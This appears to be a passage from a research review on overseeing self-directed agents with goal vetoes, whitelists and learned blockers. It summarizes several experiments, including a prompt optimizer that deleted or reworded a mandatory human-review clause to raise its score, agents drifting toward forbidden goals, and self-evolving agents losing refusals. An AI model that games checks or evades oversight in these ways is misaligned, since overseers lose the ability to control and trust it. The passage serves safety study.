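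The guarantee can disappear quickly if a developer retrains the trusted distribution on the goals the agent pursued, because the top 1% of the top 1% is the top 0.01% of the original distribution. In the example where one trusted goal in 10,000 is harmful, every proposal could be harmful after one round of retraining. An overseer who removed 90% of the harmful goals from the training data would delay this by only one round. About 0.1% of the data would be harmful after the first review, so up to 10% of the next proposals could be harmful, and all of them could be in the round after that.

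Repeated selection of this kind is a standard optimization technique, the cross-entropy method, which refits a distribution to its highest-scoring samples in each round. *The Cross-Entropy Method Optimizes for Quantiles* (Goschin, Weinstein and Littman, 2013) shows that when scores are noisy, the basic version optimizes a quantile of the score instead of its average. A goal that occasionally scores very well could therefore beat one that is better on average. A developer who wants the protection of a quantilizer should keep the trusted distribution fixed, or have people review any change to it as carefully as they reviewed the original.

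Even with a frozen distribution, someone has to choose $q$. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes $q$ as a knob that seems to improve performance as it increases risk, until the system fails, possibly suddenly. An agent that modifies itself or builds other agents also has no special reason to make its successors quantilizers, which matters for goal generators that write or train their own replacements.

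### Safety margins

A more modest measure keeps the veto but also rejects permitted goals that are too close to a forbidden one. In the ten-goal example, where the overseer forbids goals 8 to 10, a margin of one step rejects goal 7 as well.

If the agent learns where the margin lies, it can treat the margin as the new boundary. With the original weights of $e^{g/2}$, goal 7 made up 41% of accepted proposals before the margin was added, and goal 6 makes up the same share afterward, so the agent is still as concentrated at the edge of its permitted set.

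Moving the edge can still be worthwhile. Suppose the overseer has drawn the line slightly wrong, and goal 7 has a 5% chance of being harmful but goal 6 has only a 1% chance. Moving the edge from goal 7 to goal 6 then cuts the risk from the agent's favorite permitted goal to a fifth. A margin reduces the damage from drift even if it doesn't reduce drift itself. It also needs a measure of similarity that reflects consequences and not just wording. If overseers notice that the goals in the margin are usually harmless, they may gradually stop enforcing it.

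A designer could instead reward distance from the boundary, so that there is no sharp line for the agent to find. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey, 2025) uses this approach for agents with a cost budget. Most penalty methods act only after an agent has exceeded its budget, and training is often unstable near the limit. The paper's method gives the agent an incentive to stay below the limit, which turns smoothly into a penalty above it. The incentive levels off well below the limit, because an incentive that kept growing could outweigh the task. In the paper's example, a robot has to reach a rock on the far side of a pond, and too strong an incentive makes it so cautious that it never arrives.

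In the ten-goal example, an incentive of the same shape would be a bonus of $12(1 - e^{-d/2})$ for a permitted goal at distance $d$ from the nearest forbidden one. This bonus differs from the broad penalty only by a constant, so it also makes goal 4 the best permitted goal. But the designer sets its breadth directly instead of relying on how a network generalizes. Hazra and colleagues apply their incentive to an agent's total cost, so applying it to distances between goals would extend their method.

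### The cost to open-ended learning

The main objection to approving goals is that it gives up much of what makes autotelic agents useful, since researchers build them to acquire skills that nobody listed in advance. Yudkowsky's remedy is meant for a different kind of agent. Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* describes an agent that pursues limited, short-term goals that its users give it, and contrasts it with one that engages in "self-directed, open-ended operations". An autotelic agent is much closer to the second.

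A fixed whitelist conflicts almost by definition with open-endedness. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2025) defines a system as open-ended if it keeps producing things that are both novel and learnable to an observer. Novelty here means that, whatever the observer has learned so far, some later products will be harder to predict. If the observer knows the complete list of approved goals, the agent's choice of goal can never be more surprising than the least expected goal on the list. The agent could still find new ways to reach approved goals, but Yudkowsky wanted plans to be conservative too, so that an AI asked for a burrito would cook ingredients from a shop and not build nanomachines.

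The loss may be larger than the share of goals left out, because skills build on each other. Suppose a whitelist includes 80% of useful goals, chosen without knowing which goals lead to others. If a skill requires five intermediate goals, the chance that the list includes all five is about 33%. If it requires ten, the chance is about 11%.

An agent that stays close to approved examples also treats harmless novelty as a risk. *Learning a concept using only positive examples* points out that every new method of making burritos produces burritos that were unlikely under the old methods. A system that had to avoid unlikely burritos could be paralyzed, and the post offers no clear way to tell safe departures from dangerous ones. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng et al., 2025) defines a self-evolving agent partly by its autonomous exploration or self-initiated learning, so an agent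 that only worked through a list of goals supplied by people would fit the definition poorly.

Experiments on constrained agents confirm that tighter limits can reduce reward, although they used cost budgets instead of whitelists. In *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, one standard method earned less reward in every task as the safety limit tightened. Some agents were also more cautious than the limit required and left part of their budget unused.

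Sheth and colleagues argue that open-ended systems face a three-way trade-off between speed, novelty and safety. A fixed whitelist sacrifices novelty, while referring unfamiliar goals to a person, as Yudkowsky suggested for unusual steps in a plan, could be very slow. Sheth and colleagues report that FunSearch, a program-writing system, needed about a million iterations to discover a useful new method for packing items into bins. At ten seconds each, reviewing a million proposals would take one person about 69 weeks of full-time work. Automatic monitors could screen the proposals and pass on only the doubtful ones, but each monitor would have its own boundary between acceptable and doubtful proposals.

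### Widening the list in steps

Several recent designs let a whitelist grow under supervision. Yang's *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) proposes agents with signed goal contracts and an external system that refuses anything its rules don't cover. Changes that reduce an agent's authority can take effect immediately, while changes that expand it need the owner's approval. Yang has not reported an implementation. Sheth and colleagues suggest letting agents explore only within a small distance of behavior already known to be safe, and limiting how much each new product can differ from the last.

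Small steps can still add up to a large change. Reviewers might approve throwing away peelings, then a bruised apple, then yesterday's potatoes, and eventually most of the food in the fridge. If they compare each goal only with the most recently approved one, twenty small steps can take the agent twenty times as far as one step could. An agent that seeks novelty would also tend to propose goals just outside the current list, so drift could return through pressure on reviewers to approve them. Reviewers could limit this drift by also comparing each addition with the original list and capping the total distance from it.

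The path between two approved goals can also pass through forbidden ones. *Safety-Prioritizing Curricula for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Koprulu, Simão and colleagues, 2025) studies curricula, sequences of training tasks that lead towards a target. In one of its mazes, an agent starts in the bottom left corner and must learn to reach goals along the top without crossing hazards. A leading method moved the practice goals steadily towards the top and placed most of the early ones inside the hazards.

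Their alternative chooses the next distribution of goals, $\varrho$, to be as close as possible to the target distribution $\varphi$:

$$\min_{\varrho}\; W_2(\varrho, \varphi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_r(x) \ge \zeta,\;\; V_c(x) \le \tilde{D},\;\; W_2(\varrho, \varrho_+) \le \epsilon.$$

$W_2$ measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. Every goal $x$ in the new distribution must have a predicted reward $V_r$ of at least $\zeta$ and a predicted cost $V_c$ of at most $\tilde{D}$. The last condition limits each step to a distance $\epsilon$ from $\varrho_+$, a distribution built around goals that have already gone well. Training prioritizes low cost first, then high reward, and finally approaches the target with equal attention to both. In the maze, this moved the practice goals up the right-hand side, around the hazards. Across the environments Koprulu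 and colleagues tested, their method learned the best behavior and exceeded the cost limit least during training. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (2026) describes a related method that places probabilistic safety constraints on the training scenarios it generates.

With these methods, an agent can widen its goals without crossing a forbidden region, but the designers choose the target in advance, and the environment gives a numerical penalty whenever the agent touches a hazard. An autotelic agent usually lacks this help. Without a final target, it could take any direction that seemed to carry a low penalty, and nobody can determine the penalty for a new kind of goal before someone has judged it. *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery* (Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana, 2025) relies on human feedback instead. Its agents learn skills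 that are both varied and acceptable to people, and one version can be adjusted to favour variety or acceptability. The paper tests the method on navigation tasks and simulated safety environments, where people have fewer unfamiliar goals to judge than in an open-ended system.

Developers could also give an agent more freedom where mistakes do little harm. Sheth and colleagues accept weaker guarantees for art and games than for robotics or medicine. A developer could let an agent choose its goals freely in a simulation and apply a whitelist only when it acts in the world. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026) warns that each step towards robots that discover their own tasks removes another human check, and a whitelist at deployment would restore one. But free practice may leave habits that are hard to correct. In one robot-arm task in *CRAX*, agents trained first without a safety limit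 and then with one, and all but one of the methods still exceeded the limit.

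## Does a rejected goal stay attractive to the agent that proposed it?

An agent restricted to a whitelist can't act on its attraction to other goals, but an agent that faces only vetoes can keep proposing them. Yudkowsky's argument depends on a goal staying attractive after it is vetoed. If a veto made the goal and everything similar less appealing, as Armstrong hoped, the agent would have no particular reason to try a similar goal next. The effect of a veto is hardest to predict when the agent is simply shown it, because this changes only the text that the goal generator reads.

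The most direct evidence comes from language models that improve a system by trial and error. The model proposes a change and sees the test result before proposing another. Many of these setups show the model its failures and rely on it to avoid them. For example, *SkillOpt* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that edits an agent's written instructions and records each rejected edit with the drop in score it caused, so that the model can avoid repeating it. *Visible but Not Avoided* (Chen, Chen and Vong, 2026) tested whether models do avoid the failures they are shown.

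### Forty edits to choose from

Three open models (Gemma 4, Mistral Small 3.2 and Qwen3-VL, with 24 to 32 billion parameters) tried to improve a smaller model that operates phone apps from screenshots. They chose from a list of 40 named edits, such as telling the smaller model to take a deep breath or converting its screenshots to grayscale. Each of the 36 loops ran for 30 iterations. A loop kept an edit if accuracy on 60 test tasks rose by more than 0.02, which takes at least two more correct answers.

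A rejected edit stayed on the list. The model's history marked it as not kept and listed the new accuracy and two tasks the phone agent had failed. In half the loops the model saw the full history, and in the other half it saw only the last eight attempts. Testing the same edit again in the same set-up always gave the same result, so a repeat wasted an iteration.

Chen and colleagues also gave each model a fixed test, showing it 8 or 16 rejected edits, its own favorite plus a random selection of others. The models proposed a rejected edit in only 5 of 180 trials. In their own loops, they did so in 329 of the 924 valid choices they made with a rejected edit in view. Averaged over the models and two versions of the list, the rate was 0.32 higher in the loops. When rejections that had dropped out of view are also counted, combinations the loop had already tested made up 28% of valid iterations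 for Qwen, 32% for Gemma and 63% for Mistral.

The fixed test was probably easier because the models wouldn't have chosen most of the edits on it anyway. In a loop, every rejected edit is one the model chose earlier. To see whether those edits were still attractive, Chen and colleagues took 120 points from the loops, deleted the history and asked the models to choose again. The models picked a rejected edit 51% of the time without the history, compared with about 30% with it.

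These rates need a baseline, since a model that chose at random would also pick rejected edits sometimes. If $\beta$ is the model's rate and $\beta^U$ is the rate for a random choice, the study measures the preference for rejected edits by

$$\alpha = \ln\frac{\beta}{1-\beta} - \ln\frac{\beta^U}{1-\beta^U}.$$

For example, if 8 of 40 edits are rejected, a random choice picks a rejected edit 20% of the time. A model that picks one 35% of the time has an $\alpha$ of about 0.77, so its odds of picking one are a little over twice those of a random choice. Without the history, the odds were about 15 times those of a random choice for Gemma, 8 times for Qwen and 4 times for Mistral.

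The rejections don't seem to have created this preference. Edits that a model had chosen earlier in other set-ups were about as attractive to it without the history. This comparison was post hoc and covers only about 25 points per model. The models seem to have had stable preferences that a failed test did not change.

Compared with no history, including the history lowered the rate of repeats by 0.57 for Gemma and 0.36 for Qwen, but raised it by 0.31 for Mistral. Mistral repeated itself much less when Chen and colleagues deleted the failed tasks from the history, but most of the repeats came back when they replaced those tasks with unrelated text of about the same length. For Mistral, the amount of text seems to have mattered more than its content. Qwen repeated itself less in both cases, which suggests it was responding to the failures themselves.

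The models usually justified a repeat by pointing to a failed task that the edit might fix. Two language models annotated 30 sampled repeats, and one found this reason in 16 of them and the other in 21. This fits Yudkowsky's argument, since the rejection had removed an option but not the problem that made it attractive. But the stated reasons may not be the real ones. When the researchers shuffled the failures among the rejected edits, the models' choices did not follow the failures. A preference for near misses does not explain the repeats either. In an earlier study of the same task, near misses had the higher repeat rate in 23 of 57 runs, and clear failures in 24.

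### Telling the model what it may not repeat

Chen and colleagues greatly reduced repeats by adding one sentence, just before asking the model to choose, that listed the edits already in use or rejected. Giving only the names lowered the rate of repeats by 0.06. Explaining that these edits were in use or had been tried and rejected lowered the rate from 0.30 to 0.09, and all three models repeated themselves less than with the bare list. Adding "Do not propose any of them" lowered the rate to 0.03, but this last drop narrowly missed the test that the researchers had specified in advance (p = 0.054 after correction for multiple tests), and nearly all of it came from Mistral.

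A general instruction never to propose rejected edits again had much less effect, lowering the rate only from 0.33 to 0.29 in earlier loops on the same task. Models may need to see the particular edits named. But the two results are hard to compare, because the researchers tested the general instruction on whole loops and the longer sentences on single choices.

To interpret these results, Chen and colleagues separate attraction from exclusion. If $X$ is the set of rejected edits, the model picks edit $e$ with probability

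$$p(e) \propto w(e)\, e^{-\lambda \mathbf{1}[e \in X]}.$$

Here $w(e)$ is how attractive the edit $e$ is, and $\lambda$ is the strength of a penalty that applies only to rejected edits. A model's choices alone can't separate the two, since it may avoid a rejected edit because $w(e)$ has fallen or just because of the penalty.

The difference matters for the edit's neighbors. Take the earlier example in which the agent picks a forbidden goal 40% of the time and its closest permitted neighbor 30% of the time. The sentence that explained the edits' status cut the odds of a repeat to roughly a tenth of what they were. If a similar sentence acted only on the goal it named, the forbidden goal's share would fall to about 6% and the neighbor's would rise to about 47%. As with a filter, the neighbor's share of the permitted proposals would stay the same, so drift would be zero. The agent would move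 away from the edge only if the sentence also made the neighbor less attractive. If a record of refusals made the whole region more attractive, as Mistral's history did for the rejected edits themselves, showing the agent a veto could cause drift.

Models that reason before answering repeat rejected edits far less often. At 40 points taken from the loops, a version of Qwen3 that reasons at length chose a rejected edit 2 times, compared with 18 for a version that answers directly. The two versions also differ in their training, so the reasoning may not explain the whole gap. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, another reasoning model, repeated itself in 5% of its choices in the earlier loops. Exact repeats may be a small problem for today's strongest models. But a model can avoid repeats by checking a list of rejected edits, so a low repeat rate doesn't show that those edits have become less attractive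 to it.

The experiment rejected edits because they scored low, not because they were harmful. A low score is evidence that an edit doesn't help with the task, yet the models still returned to low-scoring edits. A veto for harm doesn't make a goal any less novel or instructive, so the goal might be even more likely to stay attractive. But developers train language models to avoid harm, so a model might respond more strongly to a veto for harm than to a low score.

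Chen and colleagues also counted a repeat only when a model named exactly the same edit, whereas drift involves near neighbors. Their list includes some near neighbors, such as stating that accuracy is very important, asking the phone agent to double-check its answer, and telling it to be careful and precise. If rejecting one of these made models more likely to pick another, that would be much closer to drift, but the study doesn't report that comparison.

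### Rewarding proposals that pass

Assistants that suggest tasks unprompted are more like autotelic agents under a veto, because a user can refuse each suggestion before the assistant acts. In *Proactive Agent Research Environment*, Nathani, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a simulated phone on which an assistant watches what a user does and occasionally proposes a plan. A language model plays the user, who accepts a plan if they believe it will help with one of their goals. The assistant tries to maximize both the share of the user's goals that get done and the share of its plans that the user accepts.

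In Nathani and colleagues' formal model, an accepted proposal scores 1, a rejected one scores −1 and making no proposal scores 0. A proposal with probability $p$ of acceptance therefore scores $2p - 1$ on average, which is better than making no proposal whenever acceptance is more likely than rejection. Nathani and colleagues only evaluated existing models, but they suggest using acceptance and success as rewards for training.

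Such a reward can make an agent prefer goals further from the forbidden ones. In the ten-goal example, suppose a goal earns its number in points if the user accepts it, and the overseer forbids goals 8 to 10. If goal 7 passes 80% of the time and goal 6 passes 90% of the time, they earn 5.6 and 5.4 points on average, so the agent prefers goal 7. If the reward also adds 3 points for each acceptance and subtracts 3 for each rejection, goal 7 earns 7.4 on average and goal 6 earns 7.8, so the agent prefers goal 6.

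But the reward depends on whether the reviewer says yes, whatever the reason. If the agent finds a description of forbidden goal 9 that also passes 90% of the time, that goal earns 10.5 and beats both. Rewarding acceptance discourages proposals that look doubtful to a reviewer, but it also encourages harmful ones that look harmless. Measuring success as well helps only partly, because a plan can achieve what the user wanted and still do harm that nobody checks for.

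Acceptance also depends heavily on the reviewer. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the user, it accepted 24% to 50% of proposals, depending on the assistant. Qwen 3 4B, a much smaller model, accepted 74% to 80% from the same four assistants. An agent trained against the smaller model would get far less practice at anticipating objections.

Penalizing every rejection may also discourage useful questions. *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* (2026) points out that users sometimes reject a good proposal because they can't evaluate it. In its model, the proposals that reveal most about what a user can evaluate may be ones the user will probably reject. An agent penalized for each rejection has a reason to avoid these proposals, as well as borderline questions that would help it learn the overseer's limits.

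### After the user says no

In the simulated phone environment, a rejected assistant goes back to watching, and the benchmark doesn't score whether its next proposal resembles the rejected one. *KnowU-Bench* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer, since it measures, among other things, how often an assistant stops trying after an explicit refusal. It runs assistants on an emulated Android phone, and 64 of its tasks give no instruction, so the assistant has to decide whether to act, ask or do nothing.

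The best score was 83.3%, from a version of Qwen3.5 that was very weak at judging when to act and when to stay silent. A larger version stopped 75.0% of the time but acted in only 31.8% of the cases that called for action. An assistant that rarely acts has few chances to defy a refusal, so a high stop rate is weak evidence that it has learned from one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted in 70.8% of the cases that called for action, and only 5% of its failures on these tasks involved carrying on after a refusal. Its success rates suggest that it failed about 20 tasks, so that 5% is a single case. Each task starts from a fresh copy of the phone, so the benchmark can't show whether an assistant makes a similar suggestion the next day.

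Oh, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Proactive Agents*, use Proactivity-Gym to follow assistants through seven to ten simulated days of work or daily life. Simulated users approve, decline or postpone requests according to fixed rules. The assistant may prepare something privately, suggest it or carry it out. One score is the share of tasks on which it goes as far as the user wants, given the user's preferences and any earlier approval or refusal. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average, at 52.4%.

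Much of the mismatch behind that low figure came from assistants doing too little. When users had delegated a task completely, the assistants failed to make a valid attempt at it 77% of the time. The score also combines refusals with general preferences, so it doesn't mean that assistants ignored half of all refusals. No separate score covers what an assistant proposes after a refusal.

Oh and colleagues also found that language models are lenient judges of overstepping. The models rated Claude Opus 5 about 4.7 out of 5 for being understandable and 4.6 for competence, two of their five measures of trust, although it scored 52.4% on matching how much the user wanted it to do. In a separate study, 30 people read logs of an assistant that always did correct work but sometimes ignored the user's wishes about how far to go. Their trust fell by an average of 1.86 points on a five-point scale when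 the assistant stopped respecting those wishes after having done so earlier. If a language model's approval served as the reward, training might therefore do little to discourage overstepping that people would mind.

*A Life of Its Own* (2026) describes how some existing assistants handle refusals. GAIA's prompt includes an instruction not to repeat offers that the user has declined, much like the general rule that barely reduced repeats in the experiment with 40 edits. In Leon, a model first decides whether the user's reply was a refusal. If it was, the system makes similar suggestions less often and waits longer between them. Leon's approach is closer to a penalty that spreads to neighboring goals, which could keep proposals away from the edge. But it depends on how the model interprets the reply, so a user who says "maybe later" could get too many similar suggestions or too few.

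## Do optimizers end up at the edge of what is allowed?

Even if a rejected goal stays attractive, an agent drifts towards it only if something moves its accepted proposals in that direction over many rounds. Training and selection could both do this, since they keep whatever scores well. Several experiments have applied this kind of pressure to an optimizer constrained by a rule, and their results differ on where the optimizer ends up.

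### A rule that costs accuracy

In *SPLICE*, Acharya, Studans and colleagues (2026) studied a program that improves the prompts given to a language model. In each round, one model criticizes the current prompts, another proposes edits, and the program keeps the versions that score best on a fixed set of 300 examples. The task was to grade the sentiment of snippets on a five-point scale.

The prompt also contained a contract of seven clauses. One required the model to send any snippet mentioning "film" or "movie" to human review instead of grading it, which applied to 26% of the examples. But the optimizer's score counted only correct grades, so every snippet sent to review counted as an error. A perfect classifier would score 74% if it obeyed the clause and 100% if it ignored it. Acharya and colleagues also computed a second score, hidden from the optimizer, that gave credit for sending the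 right snippets to review. A model that sent everything to review would score only about 26% on this second measure.

They ran the same optimizer in four setups, three times each. The first prevented the optimizer from editing the contract. The second let the optimizer edit the contract, and the third also merged the whole prompt into a single editable block. The fourth left the contract editable but told the optimizer not to edit it.

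| Contract | Candidates with the clause unchanged | Score the optimizer saw | Score counting the clause | Required reviews made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 456 of 456 | 49.3% | 58.5% | 66.8% |
| Editable | 6 of 336 | 59.8% | 41.4% | 0.0% |
| Editable, one block | 44 of 372 | 59.4% | 41.6% | 0.1% |
| Editable, "do not edit" | 111 of 408 | 58.9% | 40.2% | 1.4% |

The editable versions gained about 10 points on the score used by the optimizer and lost about 17 on the score that counts the clause. They were hardly any better at grading. On snippets the clause didn't cover, the frozen version was right about 55.5% of the time and the ordinary editable version about 56.2%. Breaking the clause accounts for almost all 10 points. A prompt that ignores the clause grades another 26% of the examples, and if it grades those as accurately as the rest, it gains about 15 points. The frozen version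 ignored the clause a third of the time, which would account for about 5 of those points.

When instructed not to edit the contract, the optimizer reworded the clause instead of deleting it. Without the instruction, 223 of the 336 candidate prompts had lost the clause entirely. With it, all 408 candidates kept the clause in some form, but 297 had reworded it, and the final prompts led to almost none of the required reviews. The instruction forbade rewording as much as deletion, so the reworded prompts were not permitted. But an overseer who checked only that the clause was still there would have approved all 408. Since the permitted set depends on the rule as actually applied, the reworded prompts would then have been permitted goals at the edge.

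The optimizer did not change the other clauses in any candidate. They covered things like the output format, and obeying them did not reduce accuracy. If goal generators behave the same way, drift should concentrate around vetoes that block something the generator is rewarded for. An agent that seeks novelty would have little reason to propose goals just outside a ban on goals it has already exhausted.

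Acharya and colleagues deliberately chose a clause that hurt performance when obeyed, and breaking it may have been the optimizer's only way to make a large gain. In separate runs on the same task and model, the optimizer raised accuracy by 5.9 points on the examples it used for selection but by only 0.1 on new ones. An autotelic agent that is still making progress elsewhere might have less incentive to get around a veto. The experiment also covers only one task and one model.

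### What freezing the clause didn't protect

The model made 96.5% of the required reviews before optimization and 66.8% after, although the clause was frozen and only the rest of the prompt changed. Acharya and colleagues think the new text partly overrode the clause, but they don't know which edits were responsible.

This experiment comes closest to Yudkowsky's argument. The optimizer couldn't change the clause, but its other edits had some of the same effect. The accuracy score may have favored those edits, because each missed review was a chance to earn a correct grade. But rewriting most of a prompt might also distract a model from an old instruction even when nothing rewards breaking it. Rerunning the frozen version with the score that counts the clause would help separate these explanations. If compliance still fell to about 67%, an incentive to break the clause wouldn't be needed to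 explain the drop.

Wahi distinguishes limits on a text from limits on the behavior it produces. Freezing a clause limits the text, and so does vetoing a goal based only on its description. LMA3 breaks each goal into steps, and an approved goal such as "prepare a meal" could have steps that waste food. To prevent this, an overseer would also have to review the steps or check what the agent did.

It is uncertain how much of this carries over to a trained goal generator. Wahi argues that changing a model's weights, selecting among its outputs and rewriting its prompt can all exploit the same flaw in a score. In one case he reports, a prompt change that copied a judge's preferred vocabulary raised the judge's approval rate for the system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system became no more precise at finding defects. He also shows that the three methods can't be ranked in general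 by how far each can move a model from its starting behavior. We therefore can't use the 17-point loss to estimate the size of the effect in a system like Absolute Zero Reasoner, which changes weights.

### Agents that stop short of the limit

Some optimizers stay well away from the edge. Fan and colleagues proved that the best policy uses its whole cost budget, but when they trained agents, the two methods they compared with their own both settled well inside the budget. In the task, SafetyPointGoal1, a simulated robot has to reach goals while keeping its costs within a limit. One method, CRPO, switches between raising reward and cutting cost depending on whether the agent is over budget. The other, ESPO, combines the two aims according to how much they conflict.

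Fan and colleagues' method takes the direction that would raise reward fastest and removes the part that would change the cost. It then pushes the agent towards the cost limit from either side. Of the three methods, it kept the agent closest to the limit and earned the highest reward. Because the method is built to seek the limit, this result isn't evidence that ordinary training would find it, but the higher reward suggests that the other two methods missed some available reward.

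Standard training often misses the cost limit, in either direction. Fan and colleagues present their results only as curves, but *OmniSafe* (Ji, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) reports average costs of about 19 to 34 for eight standard methods on the same task. The usual limit in this set of benchmarks is 25, so the methods reached roughly 76% to 136% of the limit. In a racing task described in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026), one method finished with an average cost of 40.7 against a limit of 25, and a calibrated method finished at 22.4.

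Stopping short could mean that something protects the agent from the edge, or only that the optimizer is weak. Fan and colleagues' analysis helps to tell these apart. Let $|\delta|$ be the unused budget, and let $g_r$ and $g_c$ be the directions in which small changes to the policy raise reward and cost fastest. If the agent spends a fraction $\beta$ of the unused budget, its reward changes by about

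$$\beta\,|\delta|\,\frac{\langle g_r, g_c\rangle}{\|g_c\|^2}.$$

The last factor is the reward gained per extra unit of cost. Suppose an agent uses 15 units of a budget of 25, and each extra unit would bring 0.4 points of reward. Using half of the remaining 10 units would gain about 2 points. An agent that misses such a gain is away from the edge because it has optimized poorly, and a better training method would move it closer. This is probably why CRPO and ESPO stayed away from the edge on this task, though two methods on one task are little evidence about other methods or tasks.

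In other tasks, the agent gains little by exceeding the limit. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) found that a larger budget barely changed the reward in most tasks where robots had to observe a speed limit. The budget mattered much more in navigation. In one task with three kinds of cost, an agent with no budget for any of them earned −0.3 points, while one with a budget of 15 for each earned 14.2. When the researchers relaxed the limits one at a time, the agent incurred more of two of the costs but hardly more of the third, which came from touching vases and was rare anyway. As with the prompt optimizer, whether an agent pushes against a limit seems to depend on whether it would gain by crossing it.

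The method in that paper also gives an agent a reason to stay below the limit. It penalizes every episode that exceeds the budget, even if the average stays below it. An agent whose costs vary has to aim below the limit to leave room for bad luck, and better optimization alone would not remove that margin. A goal generator might keep a similar margin if it lost reward for each veto and couldn't predict exactly which goals the overseer would refuse, but it would need less margin as its predictions improved.

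A goal generator may also stay away from the edge because it hasn't learned where the edge is. Agents with a cost budget receive a number showing how much is left, while a generator usually learns only whether a goal passed. This gives some protection early in training, but the protection weakens with every answer the overseer gives.

Averages can hide how an agent behaves near a limit. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two methods that exceeded their budget by the same average amount, about 2.2, on a simulated walking robot. One went over in 18% of episodes, by about 12 each time, and the other in 36%, by about 6. The near-edge share used to measure drift can also hide differences, because it counts a goal that barely qualifies as near-edge the same as one that was almost vetoed. Experimenters should also report how close the near-edge goals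 came to being vetoed.

### A learned blocker under training pressure

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues tested something more like a veto in *Trial without Error* (2017). A person watched an agent learn an Atari game for about four and a half hours and blocked any action that would cause a catastrophe. Each blocked action also reduced the agent's reward, so the method combined a filter with a penalized veto. A neural network then learned to imitate the person's decisions and took over the blocking for the rest of training.

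Atari games have no real catastrophes, so the researchers defined one for each game: moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting the agent's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level in Road Runner. With the learned blocker in place, agents mastered Pong and did well at Space Invaders without any catastrophes. In Road Runner, deaths fell from about 50 per 10,000 frames to 1. The blocker was less reliable when catastrophes took many forms and the agent kept training against it.

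The Pong blocker also stopped an agent that had previously earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone. A simple rule can therefore work even when the agent starts out inclined to do what the rule forbids. The Pong rule depended only on the paddle's position, so it had fewer loopholes than a plain-language rule about goals would have.

Despite the penalty, a trained Pong agent still attempted the forbidden action about once per 100 episodes. When the researchers turned off learning, the rate dropped to about 3 per 1,000 episodes, and it reached zero when the agent also always chose its most likely action. They concluded that the agent was forgetting, because once it had learned to avoid the zone, it was rarely penalized, and further training overwrote what it had learned from the penalty. Even after the agent had mastered the game, the probability it gave to a forbidden action varied between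 one in a billion and three in ten. Agents that were penalized but not blocked never stopped causing catastrophes.

Counting these attempts gives only a veto rate, which doesn't show whether the agent drifted. Saunders and colleagues didn't report how often the paddle hovered just above the forbidden zone. This would be easy to measure in Pong, because distance from the zone is a number of pixels and nobody has to judge which goals are similar. The researchers also trained agents without oversight, which could serve as the twin. An experimenter would exclude the frames in which the twin was inside the zone and compare how close the two paddles came to it in the remaining frames.

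The experiment also shows why a learned filter may be weakest late in training. Early in Pong, about one observation in 166 showed an attempted catastrophe, so the person could label 120 examples in about four and a half hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the zone, the rate fell to about one in 100,000. At 0.8 seconds per observation, collecting another 120 examples would have taken 110 days. If a goal generator moves towards the edge of what is allowed as its vetoes become rarer, its overseer will have few new vetoes from which to learn where the filter is wrong.

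Later work has applied human intervention to physical robots. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes RLIF as giving the robot a negative reward whenever a person starts to intervene, and HIL-SERL as storing the person's corrections as training data. In *UniIntervene++*, a second agent does most of the intervening, though a person can still take over. This agent learns alongside the robot's policy when to step in, what to do and when to give control back. A blocker that keeps learning could adapt to new situations the robot gets into, which a blocker trained once can't do. But it makes drift harder to measure, because the permitted set changes during training. An experimenter would have to judge early and late behavior by the same fixed rule.

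### Safety can decline without a veto

An agent may end up closer to forbidden goals for reasons other than vetoes. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, compared agents' safety before and after self-improvement and found that it fell after several kinds of self-improvement. They call this misevolution.

Some of the agents were Absolute Zero models, which write their own training tasks. All those tested became less safe on standard tests of harmful requests. When Shao and colleagues repeated the training for 200 steps and tested two models every ten steps, safety declined gradually. The training penalizes invalid programs and restricted packages, but nobody vetoes tasks for being harmful. The researchers also found that safety could fall even when the self-generated data contained nothing explicitly unsafe.

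Agents can change in this way without having their weights trained. One coding agent, built on a 480-billion-parameter model, wrote down strategies from earlier software tasks and read them before new ones. It refused 99.4% of harmful coding requests before it had this memory and 54.4% afterwards. Telling it to treat the memories only as references raised refusals to 66.9%. In another test, a program spent 20 rounds reorganizing the steps a model followed to write code, keeping the versions that did well on ordinary programming problems. Refusals fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The final version generated three answers and combined them, and it tended to favor the most detailed answer, which for a harmful request could be the most dangerous.

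An experimenter who vetoed these agents' goals without also running otherwise identical agents that faced no veto might blame the veto for a decline that would have happened anyway. But Shao and colleagues tested how agents respond to harmful requests, not which goals they propose. A model that refuses fewer harmful requests may still propose the same harmless puzzles.

If the agent's own model reviews its goals, a decline in refusals could weaken the veto. The model would start to approve goals it once rejected, so the veto rate would fall even if the agent's proposals stayed the same, and the agent would seem to have learned the rule. A developer can avoid this by fixing the reviewing model's weights and keeping the agent's memories out of the reviewer's prompt.

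Comparing an agent with a single twin may not be enough to show what vetoes do. In a simulated customer-service job, an agent with a memory behaved steadily for more than 50 rounds and then abruptly became unsafe. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it seems to have learned that refunds earn good ratings. Two copies of an agent could end up behaving very differently because only one of them had an experience like this. If each run had a 50% chance of such an event, a single pair would differ half the time even if vetoes had no effect, so an experimenter would need several runs with vetoes and several without.

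The twin also needs the same amount of training, so its proposer should learn from the same reward with only the veto penalty removed. Chae and colleagues found that an Absolute Zero model's outputs stayed more varied when its proposer was not trained, so some of the difference between a proposer trained on vetoes and a frozen one would come from training in general.

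## Do reasons and a way to stop change what an agent tries next?

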